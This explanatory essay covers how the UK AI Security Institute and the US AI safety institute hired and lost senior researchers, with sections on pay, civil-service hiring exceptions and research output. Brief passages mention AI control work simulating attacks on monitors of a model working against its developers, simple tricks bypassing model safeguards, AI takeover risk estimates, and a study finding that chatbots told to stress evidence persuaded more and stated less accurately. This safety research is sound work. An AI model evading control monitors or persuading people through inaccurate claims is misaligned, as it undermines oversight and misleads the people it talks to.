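# How the UK and US AI safety institutes hired senior researchers

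## The institutes and the researchers they appointed

In June 2023 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology employed roughly 1,500 civil servants, one of whom was a researcher in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years of experience and had paused a PhD in April to take the job. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and entrepreneur who became chair of the government's new AI taskforce in June, gave these figures when the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first progress report in September. By February 2024 the taskforce had become the UK's AI Safety Institute, and Hogarth had announced six established researchers who would lead or advise its scientific work. The US government also set up an AI safety institute, and in April 2024 it named Paul Christiano, a prominent AI researcher,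 as the institute's head of AI safety.

### What the institutes do

The UK institute is a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In the department's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers said its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from fast and unexpected advances in AI. They assigned its staff to evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies and academics who would otherwise not share it.

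An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Testers might check whether a model gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon, or whether a persistent user can get around its refusals. The department did not make the institute a regulator. Its evaluations have no pass mark, and its staff neither certify systems as safe nor decide whether companies may release them. Hogarth argued that a government should do the testing because AI companies would otherwise be judging their own systems. The department added that tests touching on national security need secret knowledge that only governments hold.

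Alignment is research on making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. It calls for different skills from evaluation, since evaluators measure models that others have built and alignment researchers look for better ways to build them. The UK institute does both, but evaluation came first. Geoffrey Irving, one of the six UK appointees, recalled in *Why I joined AISI* that when he started work in April 2024, most of the technical effort was still going into tests of dangerous capabilities and of safeguards. So the institute was recruiting people known for alignment when it mostly needed evaluators.

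The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. President Biden directed its creation, partly to carry out duties that an executive order on AI had given the Commerce Department. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

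### How the names changed

Both bodies have changed their names more than once, which makes documents about them confusing. UKTN (2023), a technology news site, reported that the British body began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million in funding. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September 2023 and the AI Safety Institute that November. On 14 February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation AISI.

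Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, promised in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work would not change. The new name was meant to reflect a focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. But the same announcement ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech, although the founding paper of 2023 had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the things to evaluate. At least on paper, then, the institute lost part of its original remit. That part was the closest to the expertise of Rumman Chowdhury, who was appointed in October 2023 and had stepped back before the announcement.

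After the change of government in Washington, Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. The centre stayed within NIST and continued to test models for risks involving cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick also made it the industry's main point of contact in government and gave it the job of assessing foreign AI systems. Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI. Within two weeks the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super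 Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

### The appointees

Hogarth announced the UK appointments in batches, one with each of his first three progress reports. Some of the six became Research Directors, the UK institute's title for the senior scientists who lead or advise its research teams.

| Appointee | Announced | Post held before | Research field | Role |
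|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yarin Gal | September 2023 | Associate professor, University of Oxford | Machine learning | Research Director, UK institute |
| David Krueger | September 2023 | Assistant professor, University of Cambridge | Deep learning and alignment | Helped plan the UK research programme |
| Jade Leung | October 2023 | Led governance work at OpenAI | AI governance and safety protocols | Joined the UK team; Chief Technology Officer by May 2024 |
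| Rumman Chowdhury | October 2023 | Chief executive, Humane Intelligence | Social harms of AI | Research Director, UK institute |
| Geoffrey Irving | February 2024 | Led the Scalable Alignment Team, Google DeepMind | Alignment | Research Director, UK institute |
| Chris Summerfield | February 2024 | Professor, University of Oxford | Cognitive neuroscience | Research Director for societal impacts, UK institute |
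| Paul Christiano | April 2024 | Founder, Alignment Research Center | Alignment | Head of AI Safety, US institute |

Gal, who ran Oxford's Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group, joined the taskforce on a joint appointment and kept his Oxford post. Krueger, who led a Cambridge group working on deep learning and alignment, joined the taskforce to help it decide what to research before the first global AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted that November. He returned to academic work and advocacy after about six months.

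Neither of the October recruits, Leung and Chowdhury, came from a university department or a technical alignment team. Leung had led OpenAI's work on the governance of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks), according to the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report (2023). This work covered regulation, international agreements and the safety rules a company should follow as its models improve. Chowdhury had co-founded Humane Intelligence and had earlier run Twitter's team on the ethics and accountability of machine learning. In 2023 she also led a large public event at the DEF CON hacker conference for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. The October report described her work but gave her no title. Hogarth first called her a Research Director in February, in a passage that also said the two sides would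 find other ways of collaborating.

Irving was the recruit Hogarth seems to have been proudest of. In *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) recounts with some satisfaction that when he and Rajkumar were first hiring, in July 2023, a candidate told them they might get some good people but doubted they would ever get someone like Irving. Irving's best-known idea is debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judges between them, in the hope that judging an argument is easier than finding the answer unaided. He had led safety teams at OpenAI and then at Google DeepMind, and before AI had worked on computational physics and geometry for employers including the film studio Pixar, according to LawZero's short biography, *Geoffrey Irving*. Sources date his appointment differently because he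 left DeepMind to join in December 2023, Hogarth announced it in February, and he began in April.

Summerfield, whose appointment was announced the same day, studies how human minds process information. He had begun collaborating with DeepMind when it was a small start-up, and he joined to lead work on how AI affects people and society.

Christiano is the only American appointment comparable to these. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, and did early work there on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit for theoretical work on alignment, and started a project to test companies' frontier models from outside, which later became the separate organisation METR. His testing experience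 mattered because an expert in alignment theory alone would have been an odd choice for a measurement agency. His job at the US institute was to design and run tests of frontier models, especially for capabilities that bear on national security.

Christiano also had earlier ties to the UK taskforce. In September 2023 he joined its advisory board, alongside the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. That same month, the testing project he had started, then called ARC Evals, became one of the taskforce's first partners.

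The US institute also appointed academics. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist on public service leave, and Adam Russell, an anthropologist by training who directed the AI division of a research institute at the University of Southern California. Reich was to serve as an adviser and deal with civil society groups, and Russell was to shape the institute's strategy. The institute assigned model testing to Christiano.

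### Why "senior academics" is only part of the description

A senior researcher here means someone who can set a research agenda and supervise others, and all seven people in the table qualify. Only Gal, Krueger and Summerfield were also senior academics, meaning senior researchers who held university posts. Irving came from Google DeepMind, Leung from OpenAI, and Christiano from a nonprofit he had founded. All three have doctorates, from Stanford, Oxford and Berkeley respectively, which may be one reason people group them with the professors. Chowdhury, who ran Humane Intelligence, also held a fellowship at Harvard, but she joined the taskforce as an expert practitioner.

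The difference affects whether the appointments enlarged the field of AI safety. An academic who moves into the subject from another discipline adds a person to the field, but an alignment researcher who leaves a company for a government institute does not change the field's size and leaves a vacancy at the company. The field may still grow, depending on how the company fills that vacancy. If it promotes a junior researcher and recruits a physicist to replace the junior, the field gains one person, but only indirectly, through hiring decisions the government does not control.

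Summerfield comes closest of the seven to being a clear gain for AI safety, though Hogarth said he had thought about these problems for a long time. Gal came from machine learning, the discipline that AI safety mostly grew out of, so whether he moved into the field depends on how broadly one defines it. Krueger was an academic whose group already worked on alignment. Recruiting him added nobody to AI safety, but it gave the government some of his time for half a year. An argument about "hiring academics" can easily confuse holding a university post with being new to the field.

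Joint appointments complicate the count further because a professor who keeps a university post works only part-time for the institute. The university also loses less than it would if the professor resigned.

Hogarth measured the UK team by its total years of experience with frontier AI, which rose from 3 in June 2023 to 50 eleven weeks later, 150 by the end of October and 168 by January 2024. This is a reasonable way to measure what a government can do, which was Hogarth's job, but it is a poor guide to the growth of the field, because experience hired from a company raises the government's total without changing the world's. A DeepMind veteran probably counts for more than a neuroscientist by Hogarth's measure, but adds nothing to the number of people working on AI safety.

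A researcher who changes employers can still help the field by taking up scarcer work, even though the field's headcount stays the same. Irving made this case for his own move. He argued that all of AI safety was short of people, but that the shortage was worse in technical work close to policy, particularly for senior researchers, so he expected to have more effect in government than on a company's safety team. He was also uneasy about company work because research that makes models safer can also speed up AI development.

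Irving later decided that he had undersold the move. When he left DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy, because he believed the best research needed a company's models and scale. In *Reflections on AISI*, written in 2026 as he prepared to leave the institute, he called that "a bad take" and argued that safety teams inside companies stick to a fairly narrow range of strategies, while independent groups have room to try others. Irving is not neutral, and both essays end by inviting readers to apply for jobs at the institute, but his argument about range doesn't depend on his enthusiasm for the place. If company teams all pursue similar ideas, moving one senior researcher out of them could widen what the field tries without adding anyone to it.

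Most of the UK institute's researchers are not on the list of seven. It had 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and over 30 by May, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). It now has more than 100 technical staff from companies, universities and nonprofits. Its leadership still combines academia and industry. It now lists two Research Directors: Summerfield, who still leads a laboratory at Oxford, and Pawan Mudigonda, who came from Google DeepMind.

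## How the UK institute recruited established researchers

### Counting years of experience

The Frontier AI Taskforce introduced Hogarth's count of years of experience as a public target in September 2023, and by February 2024 Hogarth was calling it the institute's "core KPI", or main performance indicator.

The team's combined experience grew by about 47 years in its first 11 weeks (roughly 4 a week), about 100 in the next 7 weeks (14 a week), and only 18 between November and January. Part of that last rise may not have come from hiring, because 23 people who stay in their jobs for three months gain almost six years of experience between them.

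If the 168 years reported in February 2024 belonged to the institute's 23 technical researchers, they averaged about 7.3 years each. This average is very uncertain because Hogarth never specified in his progress reports whose years he had counted or what qualified as "frontier" experience. If he included advisers or people on loan from partner organisations, the average was lower. He also didn't mention adjusting for part-time work, so a professor who came in one day a week may have counted as much as a full-time employee with the same career.

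Even a reliable average would be a poor measure of seniority. One researcher with ten years of experience adds as much to the total as five with two years each. The first might be able to set a research agenda and supervise the other five, or might have spent the decade working alone. Hogarth credited Irving with eight years in machine learning, and he made so much of Irving's arrival that he clearly didn't consider him equivalent to two researchers with four years each.

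The measure favoured experienced people when posts were scarce, because a veteran added more to the total than a newcomer in the same post. But it left out the ability to lead. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes Xander Davies, a 25-year-old computer scientist who runs the institute's red team. At his age, he can't have added many years to any total.

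The AI Security Institute's later advertisement for a senior scientist, *Research Director* (2025), asked directly for a proven record of leading research teams, in a company or as head of an academic laboratory. It also asked for extensive experience of modern machine learning research, typically five years or more, which the average member of the early team would have had. The advertisement listed mentoring junior and mid-level researchers first among the duties.

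### Why people joined

The Frontier AI Taskforce said the hardest part of building its team was persuading leading researchers to enter government. AI companies were paying far more than before and also offered prestige and a chance to learn. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," Hogarth wrote in October 2023.

Researchers from these companies were also used to working with large computers and unreleased models, and the taskforce tried to supply both. Several companies had promised it early access to their models, and it had helped the University of Bristol launch Isambard-AI, a supercomputer for public research. But at the end of October the taskforce was still working out the model access with the companies, and Isambard-AI had not yet been built, so the first recruits had to trust that both would come.

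Hogarth's other argument was "talent density", meaning a high proportion of excellent people in a team. Under that heading in the February report, Hogarth told readers who wanted to work with experts like Summerfield, Irving, Leung and Gal that they could apply, and listed vacancies including a head of engineering and two team leads. On this argument, a well-known researcher is worth more than their own output because other good people will follow. The candidate who doubted in July 2023 that anyone like Irving would join was also judging the taskforce by who else was likely to be there.

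There is little evidence on how well this worked. The team's total experience tripled in the seven weeks after Hogarth announced Gal and Krueger, as the argument would predict, but the taskforce was also rushing to hire before the November summit. Its progress reports give no application figures, but they mention that Hogarth learned on a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area that AI researchers had been telling people in their networks to join. These personal recommendations may well have persuaded more people than seeing a professor's name in a government report.

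The AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, a job advertisement from spring 2026, describes a specialist recruiting team that seeks out people from AI companies and start-ups who would not normally be available to government. It also uses "talent density" in a stricter sense, as a reason to turn people down. The new deputy director should be comfortable leaving a post empty rather than making a "mediocre" hire.

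Irving's account of his decision fits the appeal to mission better than the appeal to famous colleagues. He worried mainly that safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI itself. He thought that many safety methods could work in principle, but that each still had to reach important conceptual or experimental milestones before anyone could rely on it, so the field needed time. He believed that most people at the companies meant well but that market pressure pushed them towards speed. He also thought governments could help everyone coordinate on safer choices if those governments understood the risks. This gave him a reason to do technical work inside a government, in addition to the shortage of senior people there and his unease about company research.

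Irving also asked many people for advice, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice. At a meeting before he accepted, he asked what he would work on if other people already had evaluations covered. Someone replied, "What do you think?" and he wrote a long list of topics on the whiteboard. For a researcher who wants to set an agenda, that freedom was probably more attractive than a fixed job description. He then spent most of his time on safety cases, structured arguments that a particular AI system is safe enough to use.

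Irving praises his colleagues, but as something he enjoyed after he arrived. His account is one person's recollection, in an essay meant to attract applicants. A less famous recruit might not have been given the whiteboard.

### Pay

Staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, according to The New York Times, which also reported that many of them had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Giving up investments could cost more than the lost salary. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after becoming chair to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and in May 2026 the newspaper reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion.

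The institute pays researchers up to £145,000 by adding a large allowance to an ordinary civil service salary. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, an advertisement for a post at the institute, lists five levels of technical pay. A level 3 researcher gets £65,000 to £75,000, of which £35,720 is base salary. At level 7, the highest, the base salary is £68,770 and a "technical talent allowance" adds £76,230. Level 6 has the same base salary, so the two levels differ only in the allowance.

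Other departments can't easily copy this. Jarnecki and Buckley (2025), in *Recruiting and Retaining Civil Service Technologists*, attribute the institute's freedom on pay to an accounting decision. The government classed its salaries as research and development, which counts as capital spending and is exempt from normal pay restrictions. In most departments, a digital specialist at Grade 7, a middle-management grade, could earn at most £78,000. They put the institute's equivalent at around double, which is slightly too high if £145,000 is the ceiling. They wanted the department to consider the same treatment for some of its other technology jobs.

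This is a little hard to reconcile with the Frontier AI Taskforce's statement in September 2023 that its spending would be subject to the same Treasury controls as other departmental expenditure. Both accounts can be true if the Treasury applied its usual rules for capital spending to something that departments normally pay for out of their running costs.

The £145,000 ceiling applies to team leads but not to the most senior scientists. The AI Security Institute's 2026 *Workstream Lead* advertisement offered £125,000 to £135,000 for running a research team. For a Research Director, the institute gave £105,000 to £145,000 as the usual range for senior technical staff but said it would consider more. The 2026 *Chief Research Officer* advertisement from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) offered £230,000 for the institute's top scientific post. Dunton's *DSIT offers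 £174k for AI and emerging tech DG* reported £56,000 less for the director general whose group contains the institute. These advertisements are too recent to establish what Gal or Irving earned, but they show that the government is willing to pay a scientist more than the official who oversees the institute.

The same pay scale that means a large pay cut for company researchers is a raise for many academics. In August 2026 the Alan Turing Institute (2026), the UK's national institute for data science and AI, advertised for senior research associates at £57,000 to £58,482, which is below the bottom of level 3 at the AI Security Institute.

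### Exceptions to open competition

Recruiting through networks and approaching people directly are hard to reconcile with the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, which requires departments to appoint civil servants on merit after fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, the independent regulator, allows ten kinds of exception, including temporary appointments and secondments (Civil Service Commission, 2025). Departments can make many of these appointments without the Commission's approval. They need approval for any exception that is at or above Pay Band 2 of the senior civil service (roughly the rank of director), has a salary that reaches the minimum for that band, or has a fixed term longer than two years.

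Because a software engineer at the institute might earn as much as a director elsewhere in government, hiring one without open competition would need the regulator's consent. Meanwhile, candidates expected to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

In 2024 the Commission and the institute began to pilot "class approvals", in which the Commission agrees to a set number of exceptional appointments before the department knows whom it will hire. The conditions covered the type of role and how the institute chose people, which included several technical and behavioural interviews for each candidate. The institute had to report regularly on how it used the approvals, and the Commission publishes the appointments at Pay Band 2 and above. Once satisfied with the reporting,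 the Commission raised the number of exceptions, and it has since extended the approach to other organisations.

The main gain was probably speed. In 2024–25 the Civil Service Commission received 126 individual requests for new exceptional appointments at or above Pay Band 2. It approved 114 as submitted and 12 in part, and refused none. Departments may have held back their weaker cases, but on these figures the institute had good reason to worry about waiting for a decision and little reason to expect a refusal.

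The institute has used the route heavily. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 33 appointments for April to September 2025, 15 of them at the institute. All 15 were temporary appointments for 24 months, the longest term possible without further approval. The other 18 were secondments, after which a person can normally return to their employer. The institute's 15 included a head of alignment and a head of testing, but also research engineers and software engineers who were presumably listed because of their pay rather than their rank.

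The institute also hired by exception below that pay level. In August 2024, DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request said that many of the department's recent exceptional appointments were technical staff at the institute, on short terms, with skills the civil service lacked. DSIT's second *Response* (2024), two weeks later, listed 15 exceptions between 4 July and 19 August. Five were institute technical staff, four of them at Senior Executive Officer, the grade below Grade 7. So the exceptions brought in many people who were not leading figures. Class approvals also can't explain the first famous recruits, since Gal, Krueger, Leung and Chowdhury all joined in 2023, before the pilot.

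The AI Security Institute fills some senior posts through open competition. In 2026, applicants for workstream lead submitted a CV, and those interviewed presented their strategy for a research team. That campaign offered no visa sponsorship, so an experienced American without the right to work in Britain would have had to join by another route. However, the institute's careers page says it can sponsor visas and hire almost all nationalities for technical roles.

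### Joint appointments and the Alan Turing Institute

The taskforce could recruit Gal without requiring him to leave his post as an associate professor at Oxford, which he might never have resigned for a new and possibly short-lived government body. It got only part of his time, though Hogarth did not say in his announcement how much.

Britain had already tried to build a national institute largely out of people with other jobs. In the 2014 Budget the government promised £42 million over five years for the Alan Turing Institute, which a research council then set up as a partnership with five universities. Alex Chalmers, an editor at Works in Progress, interviewed current and former insiders, funders, academics and civil servants for *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025), a well-informed but hostile account of the results. Turing fellows were academics who kept their main affiliation elsewhere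 and often worked at the institute for no more than a couple of days a week. One former employee called them "a set of sole traders" with little incentive to collaborate, and said that some treated the place as "a fancy coffee room". Chalmers concluded that this made it hard for the institute to build a research culture or any capability of its own.

Chalmers described other problems besides part-time work. The founding universities funded the institute and also received its grants. In 2019 they paid in £5 million and got £9.8 million back. The institute had a vague remit and took on consultancy work for companies, and its senior academics were slow to take language models seriously. Full-time staff with the same funders and remit might have done little better. Chalmers's sources are mostly anonymous, and an independent review was less critical. According to Times Higher Education's *Alan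 Turing Institute governance 'not fit for purpose'* (2024), the reviewers found clear value in the institute's work but thought its governance was holding it back.

Critics also disagree about the remedy. In a later article, Chalmers (2025) blamed ministers for outsourcing science policy to universities and research councils when they should have invested in critical capabilities. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist who worked at the Turing Institute, called its original set-up exclusive and fragmented in the slides for *Ten years of Turing* (2025). He thought it should have included everyone from the start and not been centred on London, which is close to the opposite of how the government built the AI Security Institute.

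The best evidence for Chalmers's point about culture is the Turing Institute's defence and security programme, for which Chalmers makes an exception. The programme has its own team and research agenda, and Chalmers reports that outside researchers respect its work. It also has closer ties to the intelligence agencies and a clearer purpose than the rest of the institute, so staffing alone doesn't explain its success. The AI Security Institute is much more like that programme than like the Turing fellowships. The government employs most of its researchers directly, they work on a common agenda, and no university has a financial stake in what they choose to study. Among so many full-time colleagues, a few professors on joint appointments are unlikely to turn it into a group of researchers who each work alone.

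They could still be hard to reach, which matters more for a director than for an ordinary researcher. The institute's later terms partly guard against this. In its 2025 advertisement for a Research Director, the institute welcomed heads of academic laboratories and was open to secondments, but required at least three days a week in the London office and a stay of at least 12 months. A professor could meet those terms while on leave from a university, but could hardly do so with a full teaching load.

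The institute employs its researchers full-time, but many of the people it hired by exception have 24-month contracts. A team whose members may all leave within two years could struggle to keep a research culture, though for a different reason from the Turing Institute's.

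## What the appointees did, who objected and who left

### Research under Irving, Summerfield and Gal

Geoffrey Irving's job at the UK institute changed over the roughly two years he held it. He estimated in *Reflections on AISI* that he first spent about 80% of his time on safety cases and 20% on broader advice, on topics from the statistics of evaluations to how soon powerful AI might arrive. By the end he was spending 20% on alignment and 80% on advising most of the institute's research teams. His title also changed, from Research Director to Chief Scientist.

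Irving and his colleagues started a Safety Case Team soon after he arrived, then split it into several teams because different risks needed different work. AI companies already had safeguards to stop people using their models to make biological weapons, so researchers could try to break those safeguards. But no company had defences to test for AI control, which means keeping a system in check even if it is working against its developers. The researchers therefore played games in which one side simulated the defences and the other attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun using monitors for AI control. The alignment team, whose research Irving led, also ran the £30 million Alignment Project, according to Resolution, the nonprofit he later founded.

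The 80% that went on advice is hard to judge. Irving gives one clear example from his first few days, when officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, which AI companies made at the May 2024 summit in South Korea. He says he often saw technical research inform important policy choices, but that much of this happened behind the scenes. He may well be right, but outsiders can't easily check.

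Summerfield's work is easier to inspect because much of it is public. The AI Safety Institute gave him a team of engineers, researchers and social scientists. The largest published result, an experiment on political persuasion, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 76,977 people in the UK talked to 19 language models about 707 political issues. Summerfield is the last of the ten authors, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher.

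Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 1 to 100, talked to a model, and then rated it again. *Researchers find what makes AI chatbots politically persuasive* describes a control group that discussed the same issues with the same models, but the researchers had not told those models to persuade anyone. This let the team separate the effect of persuasion from that of talking about the subject. The team varied the models' size, extra training and instructions, and how much the models tailored their arguments to the individual. It also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

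Beckwith, in *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots*, reports that extra training and instructions did more to make AI persuasive than larger models or personal tailoring, which many people had expected to be the danger. Even small, freely available models could persuade people effectively, he reports. If so, a government that watched only the largest models would miss part of the risk. DIGIT reports that telling a model to emphasise facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to persuade. This is a relative figure, so if the basic instruction moved people by 10 points, the instruction to emphasise evidence would move them by about 13. That instruction also made the models less accurate, possibly because they ran out of good evidence and turned to weaker material.

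People who change a rating don't necessarily change their behaviour. Hackenburg, Summerfield and others examined this problem in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026).

Gal contributed to the institute's work on safeguards, but it is less clear how much of that work he led. On his University of Oxford page, he writes that he founded the Safeguards team while he was a Research Director at the taskforce. However, Xander Davies's profile on the website of OATML, Gal's research group, credits him with founding and leading the adversarial machine learning team, also called Safeguards Analysis. Davies became one of Gal's PhD students in 2024. Both accounts could be true if Gal began the work and Davies built and ran the team, which would be a common arrangement between a professor and a younger researcher.

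Gal also worked with institute staff on a 2025 study of openly available models, which developers cannot recall after release. The researchers removed dangerous knowledge from the data before training a model on it. Gal's Oxford college, Christ Church, quoted Stephen Casper, an institute researcher, as saying that the model then had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even when the team tried to train it further.

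### How much of the growth came from senior hiring

The UK team grew from one AI researcher in June 2023 to over 30 in May 2024, and now has more than 100 technical staff. In February 2024 Hogarth was aiming for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. He used the names of well-known appointees to attract applicants, but the institute was gaining other advantages at the same time, so the appointees may not explain all of the growth.

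The taskforce had its £100 million from the start, as Computer Weekly reports, five months before Hogarth named Gal as its first Research Director. The AI Security Institute now receives £66 million a year and has the backing of the prime minister's office. It also has priority access to a national computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. The persuasion team acknowledged in its preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), that it used the Isambard-AI supercomputer, which is part of that programme.

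Access to unreleased models also depended heavily on politics. Nine leading AI companies agreed at the November 2023 summit to work with governments on testing their next models before release. Gal and Leung may have helped convince the companies that the British team was competent, but a professor could hardly have brought those companies and the governments of 11 countries together.

Irving and Summerfield also arrived too late to have influenced much of what the institute did in its first year. The institute had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024, the month Hogarth announced their appointments. In April, the month Irving started, it ran the tests behind its first technical blog post, which reported that even basic tricks could get around the safeguards on leading models. In May it released Inspect, free software for testing models. Gal and Leung were there for most of this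 period, so they could have had more influence.

Nate Burnikell, a career civil servant, also ran much of the research. According to an official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he headed the taskforce's safety work before it became the institute. He later set research strategy and led the technical teams as deputy director of the research unit. His earlier government jobs included work on COVID-19 and on housing Ukrainian refugees. Burnikell could not have replaced Irving as a technical adviser, but the institute might have struggled to grow past 100 technical staff if Irving had also had to manage them.

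### Departures from the UK institute

Krueger was among the first to leave, after about six months. When the taskforce announced his role in September 2023, BusinessCloud described it as consultative, so his return to academic work looks more like the end of a short assignment than a resignation.

Chowdhury's exit is harder to explain that way. Hogarth said in February 2024 that she left partly to keep concentrating on her other projects. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, called her departure a "notable loss" in its *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024). The institute appointed Summerfield to lead its work on society, but as a neuroscientist he did not bring the same expertise as Chowdhury, who had spent years looking for bias in commercial systems.

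Rajkumar, the researcher who was there before everyone else, left the civil service in August 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024).

Leung stayed at the institute and rose to more senior roles. In August 2025, while she was still its Chief Technology Officer, the prime minister made her his AI adviser. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* pointed out that the institute therefore no longer had her full attention. She has since given up the adviser's post and is now the institute's vice-chair.

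The directors changed quickly too. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, took a more senior job in the department in autumn 2025. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, replaced him as interim director and returned to GCHQ in 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reports that the new director is Henry de Zoete, a technology founder and former government adviser who helped set up the institute. Burnikell became chief strategy officer at the same time.

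Gal is a former Research Director of the AI Security Institute and now an expert adviser to it, according to his Oxford page. The institute no longer lists him among its leaders, but its staff page *Yarin Gal* still gave his old title in May 2026, so the date of the change is uncertain.

Irving's departure was probably the biggest loss. In 2026 he announced that he was leaving for family reasons and returning to the San Francisco Bay Area, where he would start a nonprofit for alignment research. He had mixed feelings about going and called the institute his favourite job so far. He said he would stay on as an adviser.

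Other members of the institute's alignment team left with Irving. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported in June that researchers from the team had joined with Timaeus, a start-up working on the theory of alignment, to form an organisation called Sequent. Two weeks after the launch they renamed it Resolution, because they had discovered another new company called Sequent, founded by a friend of Irving's. Irving, in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*, confirms that the two names refer to the same organisation. Its founding team includes Irving and two other members of the alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, and more of their colleagues were due to follow.

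Resolution plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. It expects to hire experienced researchers and does not currently plan to take on people who need substantial mentoring. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on its hiring and its need for computing power.

The institute lost its chief scientist and part of a specialist team at about the same time. They all stayed in AI safety, and the field may have gained an organisation that would not otherwise exist. The founders say one of their main reasons for joining forces was that they had worked together while some were at the institute and others at Timaeus. If so, the government helped to create a research group that then left for private funding.

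Of the six people Hogarth announced, only Summerfield is still a Research Director, alongside Mudigonda.

### The objection to Christiano

The UK departures caused little public argument, but the American dispute began before Paul Christiano had started work. In March 2024, VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that staff and scientists at NIST had threatened to resign over his expected appointment. Its two anonymous sources said that Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, had ordered the appointment, and one claimed that officials had rushed him through hiring without anyone knowing.

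Staff reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism would damage the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to work out how to help others most. Some of its members are longtermists, who prioritize humanity's distant future, and many worry that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Critics argue that this worry distracts from harms that researchers can measure now, such as bias and misinformation.

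Christiano had also given unusually high estimates of the danger. In a 2023 podcast, he put the chance of an AI takeover that killed people at 10% to 20%, according to an Ars Technica passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*. He said the overall chance of "doom" might approach 50% shortly after AI reached human level. The article shortened this to a 50% chance that AI development could end in doom, leaving out the condition that AI had reached human level. The Slashdot headline also misstated his job, since Elizabeth Kelly ran the institute.

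There is little evidence of a staff revolt. VentureBeat said its sources had direct knowledge of the situation, but not whether they worked at NIST. It named no objectors and did not say how many people had threatened to resign. It had asked Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano for comment but had received no replies when it published. Ars Technica called the report controversial and referred to the opposition as rumours. No NIST scientist appears to have resigned publicly over the appointment.

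Still, some resentment would not have been surprising. In December 2023, members of both parties on the House science committee had criticised NIST for not being transparent about planned research grants for the new institute and for not announcing a competition. One possible recipient was RAND, a think tank that VentureBeat also linked to effective altruism. A NIST scientist with no strong view of Christiano's beliefs could have objected to another apparently hurried decision.

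Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, made the best case for the appointment in comments to VentureBeat. President Biden's executive order had asked NIST to work on whether AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Kaushik thought Christiano "extremely qualified" for this. Christiano was an expert in testing AI models, not in weapons, so "extremely qualified" fits best if it refers to designing the tests. Kaushik also argued that NIST had to hire quickly to meet the order's tight deadlines. But he understood why NIST's scientists were apprehensive, and said Raimondo should reconsider if the appointment would drive away the agency's best people.

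Christiano's forecasts were a weak reason to reject him. Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe as NIST measures a physical quantity, and his estimates were personal judgements. A good test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon should give the same result whatever its designer thinks about extinction. His views could have affected which tests the institute ran, but the executive order had already set some of those priorities. If the anonymous account was accurate, the worry about how officials had hired him was more reasonable.

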